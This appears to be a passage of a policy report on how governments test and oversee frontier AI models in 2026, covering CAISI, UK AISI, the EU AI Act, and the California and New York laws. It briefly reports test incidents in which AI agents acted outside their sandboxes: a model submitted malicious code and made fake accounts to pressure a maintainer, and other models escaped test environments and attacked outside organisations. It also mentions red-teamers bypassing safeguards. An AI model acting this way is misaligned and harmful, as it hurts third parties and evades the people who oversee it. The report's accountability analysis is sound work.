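In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and research their capabilities and security risks, and Microsoft also agreed to develop shared datasets and testing procedures. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements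 also allow testing in classified settings.

Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that the details of the May agreements then disappeared from the department's website. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. So the public knows which five companies have agreements with CAISI but very little about what they promised.

CAISI is also small for the job. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's findings. A bill before Congress in July, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The bill would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration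 to close, but companies could presumably still ignore its findings.

### The June 2026 order

By spring 2026, AI models could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the White House came under pressure from several directions. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to vet models before release. But even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

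In May Trump declined to sign a draft order that would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, which set a limit of 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shorter limit the only substantive change from the draft.

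The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using any part of this procedure to create a mandatory licence or approval.

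Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave officials three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and nothing in this part of the order concerns biological weapons. Federal officials therefore see results like those of Anthropic's virology trial only if a company shares them under its CAISI agreement or by some other route.

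The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen American cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. The cybersecurity argument seems reasonable as far as it goes. If a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, the people who defend those systems need it before attackers get something similar.

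The order gives no reason for keeping the benchmark and threshold secret. One possible reason is that a public list of tasks would reveal to foreign intelligence services what American agencies can test for. Another is that companies could train a model to score just below a published threshold.

The objections are mostly about who can check how officials use the scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone, and that officials might use the review period to extract concessions. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract thieves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article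 from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that advanced AI deserves some attention from security officials but objects that a narrow group is deciding who may use it, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

### Delays without a licensing law

"Voluntary" does not fully describe companies' dealings with the government in the same few weeks. By early July, according to Transformer, the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the Anthropic case, the Congressional Research Service says the government required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

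CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and the centre's head was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision, which the Commerce Department formally made after presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed for influence. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

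This account depends partly on unnamed sources, and a classified assessment might have mattered more than they knew. If the account is right, a company cannot assume that cooperating with CAISI will protect its release date, and outsiders should not treat the end of a delay as evidence that a model passed its tests.

### Secret findings and secret rules

In June 2026 the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and the effort to secure critical infrastructure. But he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI had performed a public service by documenting security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible".

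Budd's example is a good one because the security argument for withholding test results is much weaker for DeepSeek's models than for unreleased American ones. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's open models, so a CAISI report gives attackers little that they couldn't find themselves, but a small business choosing a model would probably never run the tests. A rule that delayed or cut reports on unreleased American models could have exempted the DeepSeek reports.

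The executive order had set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework, which would describe for companies how early access works. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. Although the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

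What is known comes mainly from people who attended White House meetings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- The framework covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, and it defines neither of those terms clearly.
- It excludes open models, meaning those that anyone can download.
- During the review, only a limited number of government employees can use a model, which the government keeps in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access.
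- Officials from several offices conduct the review together.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

The access limits and logs are sensible because a copy of an unreleased model would be valuable to thieves. Testing near-final versions makes the results more relevant to the released model, but leaves less time to fix serious problems. Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Testing them before release matters more because a company can switch off or repair a closed model after release, but cannot recall an open one from people who have already downloaded it.

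None of these points would help an attacker much, and companies outside the meetings needed to know them. Senate Democrats complained at the time about the administration's lack of clarity (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, Fortune).

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, as it explains in its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important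 documents.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages, no part of which the government considered fit to release. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice.

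The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It also fits poorly with the official's remark in August suggesting that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or the official was speaking loosely. A court may decide whether the exemptions apply. Until then, a company deciding whether to join has to ask the government for the rules, which its competitors may have helped draft.

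### CAISI and the White House

In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent director. A director appointed in April had lost the job within days, and his successor had resigned a few months later.

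Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A powerful patron would help a testing centre that nobody listens to, but the arrangement would be easier to trust if CAISI still published its reports. Outsiders could then notice if the reports became gentler or stopped mentioning certain companies, but they have had no new ones to compare since June.

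The administration has meanwhile turned to private auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to maintain strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

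In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should have an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines requires a company to give CAISI its test results or the auditor's report.

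### Britain's voluntary model

UK AISI also depends on the goodwill of companies. It has no regulatory power and gets no information about how companies train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Yet it seems to have had more influence than CAISI. Transformer attributes this to the British institute's close links with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and notes that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Its larger budget must help too. The Associated Press report put CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

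The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps much of its research private, but it has published findings since May 2024, when its *Fourth progress report* announced results on cyber, chemical and biological risks, and on safeguards and autonomy. The tests covered models that were already public, which the institute identified only by colour. This protected its relationships with the companies, but customers could not tell which model had done badly.

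Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from tests going back to November 2023. On average, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This kind of finding can help a minister decide how much to spend on cyber defence, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model. For that, readers mostly have to look in the companies' system cards, where each company decides how to describe the institute's findings.

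The institute has been unusually open about a failure of its own. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing took actions against real people and systems outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and found no resulting real-world harm. It published an incident report, then an analysis of why the model behaved that way, and has tightened its security and monitoring.

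Government testers often work with weakened safeguards and give the model tools, passwords and internet access, so a badly isolated test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Any agreement to give a government a model should specify how the testers will isolate it, who will watch it while it runs, and how quickly each side must tell the other about an incident. If a similar incident had happened at CAISI after June, the public might never have learned of it.

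Because the system was voluntary, a company could also leave UK AISI out. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first such omission, though ITPro could not confirm the reason. City AM reported the same month that Washington had asked companies to let American agencies test first. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the week before.

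If City AM's report is correct, the British institute's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. The June order also suggests this, because federal agencies get a model before any "trusted partner" does, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as one. The two countries have agreed to share research and testing, but a summary of American findings would not let British testers try their own methods.

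Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August and did not rule out a law requiring tests before release, according to eWeek. A British law could presumably require a test before a company sells a model in Britain. The government would find it much harder to use such a law to obtain a model that a company had not yet released anywhere.

### What the testers found

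The clearest evidence that this kind of sharing works comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products. CyberScoop reports that the companies had given government researchers access to models, misuse filters, and training data. The Star reports that UK AISI gets no information about training, but this may describe its usual access, with the 2025 work an exception. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the collaborations were voluntary.

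OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for someone. Under some conditions, an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of what the agent could access. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to engineering changes. Anthropic reported that government testers had found several ways to get around its filters, one of which led it to redesign part of the system.

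These are good results, and the companies' own teams had missed the problems. In each case the company could fix the weakness without cancelling a product or delaying it much, so its interests matched the testers'. There is less public evidence about what happens when testers find something that can't be fixed quickly, such as a dangerous ability in the model itself. The accounts also come from the companies, which had a strong incentive to describe the problems they had solved, and readers can't tell how many others remained.

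More recently, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found fewer because it has fewer people. It may also have found vulnerabilities that it reported privately or that the government classified.

NIST had left important findings unpublished even before the order of June 2026. In October 2024 it helped run a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, including leaking personal data and producing misinformation. NIST wrote a report on the exercise but never published it. WIRED revealed this in August 2025, and people involved told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

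Like "0 out of 50", the number 139 is hard to interpret without details such as the number of attempts, which the report presumably included. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance for assessing AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vague to apply. Other companies could have used the findings to check their own products, and anyone following the guidance would have learned which parts needed improvement.

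### Promises to warn governments

Between formal tests, governments depend on companies to tell them when something goes wrong or a model becomes more dangerous than expected. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* described the 2023 White House commitments as voluntary and sometimes vague. Later company policies are more specific but still leave much to the company's discretion.

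Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is a typical example. Under it, the company "aims" to share information with appropriate authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level of ability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. Google decides whether the model has reached that level, whether its safeguards have dealt with the risk, which authorities are appropriate, and whether telling them would help. It could therefore share nothing with anyone for years without breaking this commitment.

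Anthropic's policy from the same year was firmer. It committed the company to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. When Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, officials could at least check whether they had received a notice. But Anthropic decided when a model needed the stronger protection, and the policy did not specify what the notice should contain or how soon it had to arrive.

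A promise that officials could rely on would name the agency, the test result that triggers a notice, the deadline and the documents to be sent. For example, a company might promise to send CAISI the scores and transcripts within five working days of any result that crosses one of its published thresholds, whether or not staff think the safeguards are good enough. The company would still control which tests it runs, but it could no longer wait until it had decided how serious the danger was before telling anyone else.

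## Reports that EU, California and New York law require

Laws in the European Union and California replace some of this discretion with fixed duties, and New York's law will do the same when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act gives officials the most information because it requires companies to send them the actual test results. The two state laws mainly require companies to publish summaries and report serious incidents.

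| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Much as in California |
| Who receives the reports | AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services |
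| Test results in the main report | All relevant results, with samples | Summaries | Summaries |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

### The EU's model report

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times as high. The AI Act's text as amended in July 2026 covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

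Article 55 of the act requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. It leaves most of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the act. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

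Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office a *model report* for each model with systemic risk. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. It must also explain how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply. For each relevant evaluation, the company adds at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more.

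The company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The code requires companies to give these conditions, the samples and the account of elicitation to the AI Office, but not to the public. Reed and colleagues found that published system cards lacked roughly this information.

A company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market, so the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read it before release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for release but can leave out the test results.

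Companies must send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the original justification. They cannot redact the copy that goes to the AI Office unless a national security law requires it. Under that exception, if the US government classified an American company's score on the government's secret cyber benchmark, the company could presumably leave the score out of its European report.

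### Outside evaluators and the public summary

The code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A company doesn't need independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find suitable ones after reasonable efforts. A company that uses either exception must justify doing so in its model report.

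The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but it relies on the company to judge which updates are minor. The second could become common, since few organisations can test for both biological and cyber risks, and most of them are already busy. The AI Office has started to define which evaluators count as suitable. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

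Evaluators who get the work must have adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal calculations, and the version with the fewest safeguards, depending on the test. After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission text bars companies from retaliating against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

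Companies objected to parts of this while the experts were still drafting the code. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that the code should make external assessment voluntary because the AI Act allows either internal or external testing. This reading is reasonable, since the act's preamble mentions both. It also suggests that a company that refuses to sign the code might be able to rely on internal testing alone, at least until a court or the Commission decides otherwise.

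The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if publication is needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company initially decides whether publication is needed. A thorough system card would probably satisfy the requirement, and a summary of a page or two might too.

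### How the Commission can enforce the act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since then it has also been able to fine companies for breaking the rules, giving incorrect answers or refusing access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who decide to evaluate a model ask for its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch what they test. They can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, after checking for any contracts between the experts and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

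If the Commission intends to fine a company, it first sends its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the European market even before opening proceedings, a power that CAISI and UK AISI lack. It can do this if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three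 organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

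The Commission is now reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this exemption as the main uncertainty in the case. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the companies had meant to keep their models isolated, so it isn't clear that an accidental escape counts as such testing. People familiar with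 the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the companies win this argument, the act will barely regulate the period when models are least restricted and least understood, but if the Commission wins, companies will have to treat their own test environments as open to inspection by regulators.

### What California makes companies publish

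California's law relies more on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

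California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what thresholds it has chosen to use, and how it reduces the risks.

Whenever a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a *transparency report*. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card. The law does not specify how long the summaries should be, and does not require human baselines, sample answers, or details of elicitation.

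Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. This addresses a gap in the EU's scheme, where the deadline for the model report depends on release. A company could use a powerful model to write code and run experiments for months before releasing it, and the model might evade its controls during that time. However, officials receive only a summary, and only if the company has made an assessment.

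Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The legal definition is narrower than the term suggests. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Developers might therefore not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face incident in California, although safety officials would surely want to know about the hacking of another company.

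The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law also protects employees who report dangers. This could be one of its more useful provisions, since employees know what a summary has left out.

### An accusation against OpenAI

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

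OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it did not believe this model could. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and Fortune reported no penalty or lawsuit.

The dispute was about OpenAI's own wording, because SB 53 mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves. This makes the promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" can obey the law much more easily than one that promises a specific safeguard at a specific threshold. Anyone reviewing a new version of a framework should compare it with the old one and ask why the company removed any precise commitment.

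### The California experts' case for outside assessment

In writing *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature drew on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned and that the law cites in its opening findings. The experts argued that companies' own tests were not enough, because outsiders are more numerous than a company's staff, have a wider range of expertise, and have less reason to play down what they find. They pointed to the tobacco industry, whose companies had known much more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

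It also warned that researchers who test models without permission may lose their accounts or face legal threats. It recommended a *safe harbour*, legal protection for people who test in good faith, similar to the protection some companies give researchers who look for flaws in their software.

SB 53 adopted little of this. Legislators removed a section that would have required third-party audits, and the final law requires large developers only to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. A developer can lawfully disclose that it used none. Journalists and customers can see that and ask about it, but the experts' argument supports a duty closer to the EU code's.

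### New York, and attempts to override the states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally rather different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to change it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences.

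New York's amended RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework. The law firm Davis Polk adds that developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report incidents.

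New York differs most in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and in its regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could demand more detail later without new legislation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

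The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But an executive order can't override a state law without Congress or a court.

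Members of Congress have written at least two drafts that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June proposal in the House by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Replacing the California and New York disclosure laws with a power to block releases could improve safety, depending on who held the power and whether they used it. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applies and companies should prepare for New York's law to take effect.

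### One test result under three laws

Suppose a large American developer trains a model in autumn 2026, uses it internally, and releases it in California, New York and the EU on Monday 1 February 2027. In November the company runs a virology trial like Anthropic's. Twenty biologists use the model, and their protocols average 2.1 critical failures. An average below 1.8 would concern the company, so this result is slightly above its threshold. However, four of the 20 protocols contain no critical failures.

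| Document | Who reads it | What it would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary of internal-use risk | California's emergency office | Nothing about the trial, which concerns misuse by customers |
| EU model report | AI Office | The full result, with scoring, elicitation and at least five samples |
| California transparency report | Everyone | A summary, perhaps just that the model stayed below the threshold |
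| New York publication | Everyone | Probably the same text as in California |
| EU public summary | Everyone | A high-level description of the risk, possibly without the trial |

The four flawless protocols are the most worrying part of the result, but the average hides them. A Californian reading "the model did not reach our threshold" would not know they existed. The AI Office should learn about them, because the code requires developers to report all relevant results and any individual record that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

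If the company reported only the average and five of the 20 protocols, chosen at random, the AI Office would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the four flawless protocols. If only one protocol had been flawless, the chance would be 25%. An official who sees a narrow pass should therefore ask for all 20.

The AI Office might also get the result late. With the maximum good-faith delay, the full report would arrive on 22 February, three weeks after customers started using the model.

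None of the three laws treats a worrying test result as an incident. If the company finished its trial in November and was alarmed by the result, it could legally wait until February to tell officials. If somebody then used the model to cause a disaster, a reporting deadline would start under each law. The EU would require the most extensive reporting. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists what companies must include, such as the chain of events, the model's role and a root-cause analysis. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

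### Whether the duties are worth their cost

The best reason for legal duties is that they apply to companies that would rather not take part. Nothing happened to companies that fell short of their White House commitments, and Anthropic could reportedly leave UK AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1. Under the AI Act, a company that ignored a formal request for access would risk a fine.

Legal duties also make companies easier to compare. An official with model reports from three developers can check whether one put much less effort into elicitation than the others, or used an easier human baseline. This benefit is mostly limited to the EU. California's law allows two companies to publish summaries that have almost nothing in common.

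For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million, or about ten minutes' revenue. A company could commit several violations, and a lawsuit would embarrass it, but a $1 million penalty is unlikely to influence when it releases a flagship model.

Companies, however, complain about cost and duplication. A second submission in the German lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to giving outsiders broad access after release and suggested that the code accept alternatives such as bug bounties. Preparing evaluations, samples and six-monthly updates takes skilled staff away from other safety work. But a company that has tested its model properly already has most of this material, and the code lets smaller companies provide less detail.

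Duplication seems a modest problem for the main reports. A system card can satisfy California's law, New York's law is similar, and the EU lets companies refer to documents they have already submitted. METR (2025) has released an example framework, based on both the EU code and SB 53, that anyone can copy. Incident reports are a bigger problem because a company must deal with several definitions and deadlines during an emergency. Regulators could fix this by agreeing to accept a common form that companies submit within 72 hours and add details to later.

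The lack of qualified officials is a more serious objection. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If ten companies each had two models that needed a report every six months, the office would receive 40 reports a year, or one per safety employee. These employees also have to investigate incidents, negotiate with companies and run evaluations, and only some of them could tell a good virology protocol from a bad one. The California agency that receives reports mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the New York agency mainly supervises banks and insurers.

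An unread report still has some value, because a company that lies in it takes a legal risk and investigators can consult it after an accident. But it provides no early warning, and outsiders can't currently tell which reports anyone has read. The AI Office could publish the dates it received and finished reading each model's full report, and whether it asked for more samples, without revealing anything sensitive.

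## Running an independent review of a company's safety report

Regulators have more reports than their staff can read, and the public mostly gets summaries. An external reviewer can help both. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, with detailed notes on how it conducted them, so these reviews are a good way to learn the procedure.

In a review, an outsider looks for mistakes in the company's evidence and argument instead of running new tests on the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, makes the same distinction.

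A review is usually cheaper than new testing, and it can cover subjects that testing the model can't, such as how much of the model's internal use the company monitors. But the reviewer mostly has to rely on the company's data, as does an official who gets only test results.

### Choosing reviewers

A reviewer must know enough to recognise a bad test and be financially independent enough to report an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

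Personal ties are harder to deal with than financial ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standard for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

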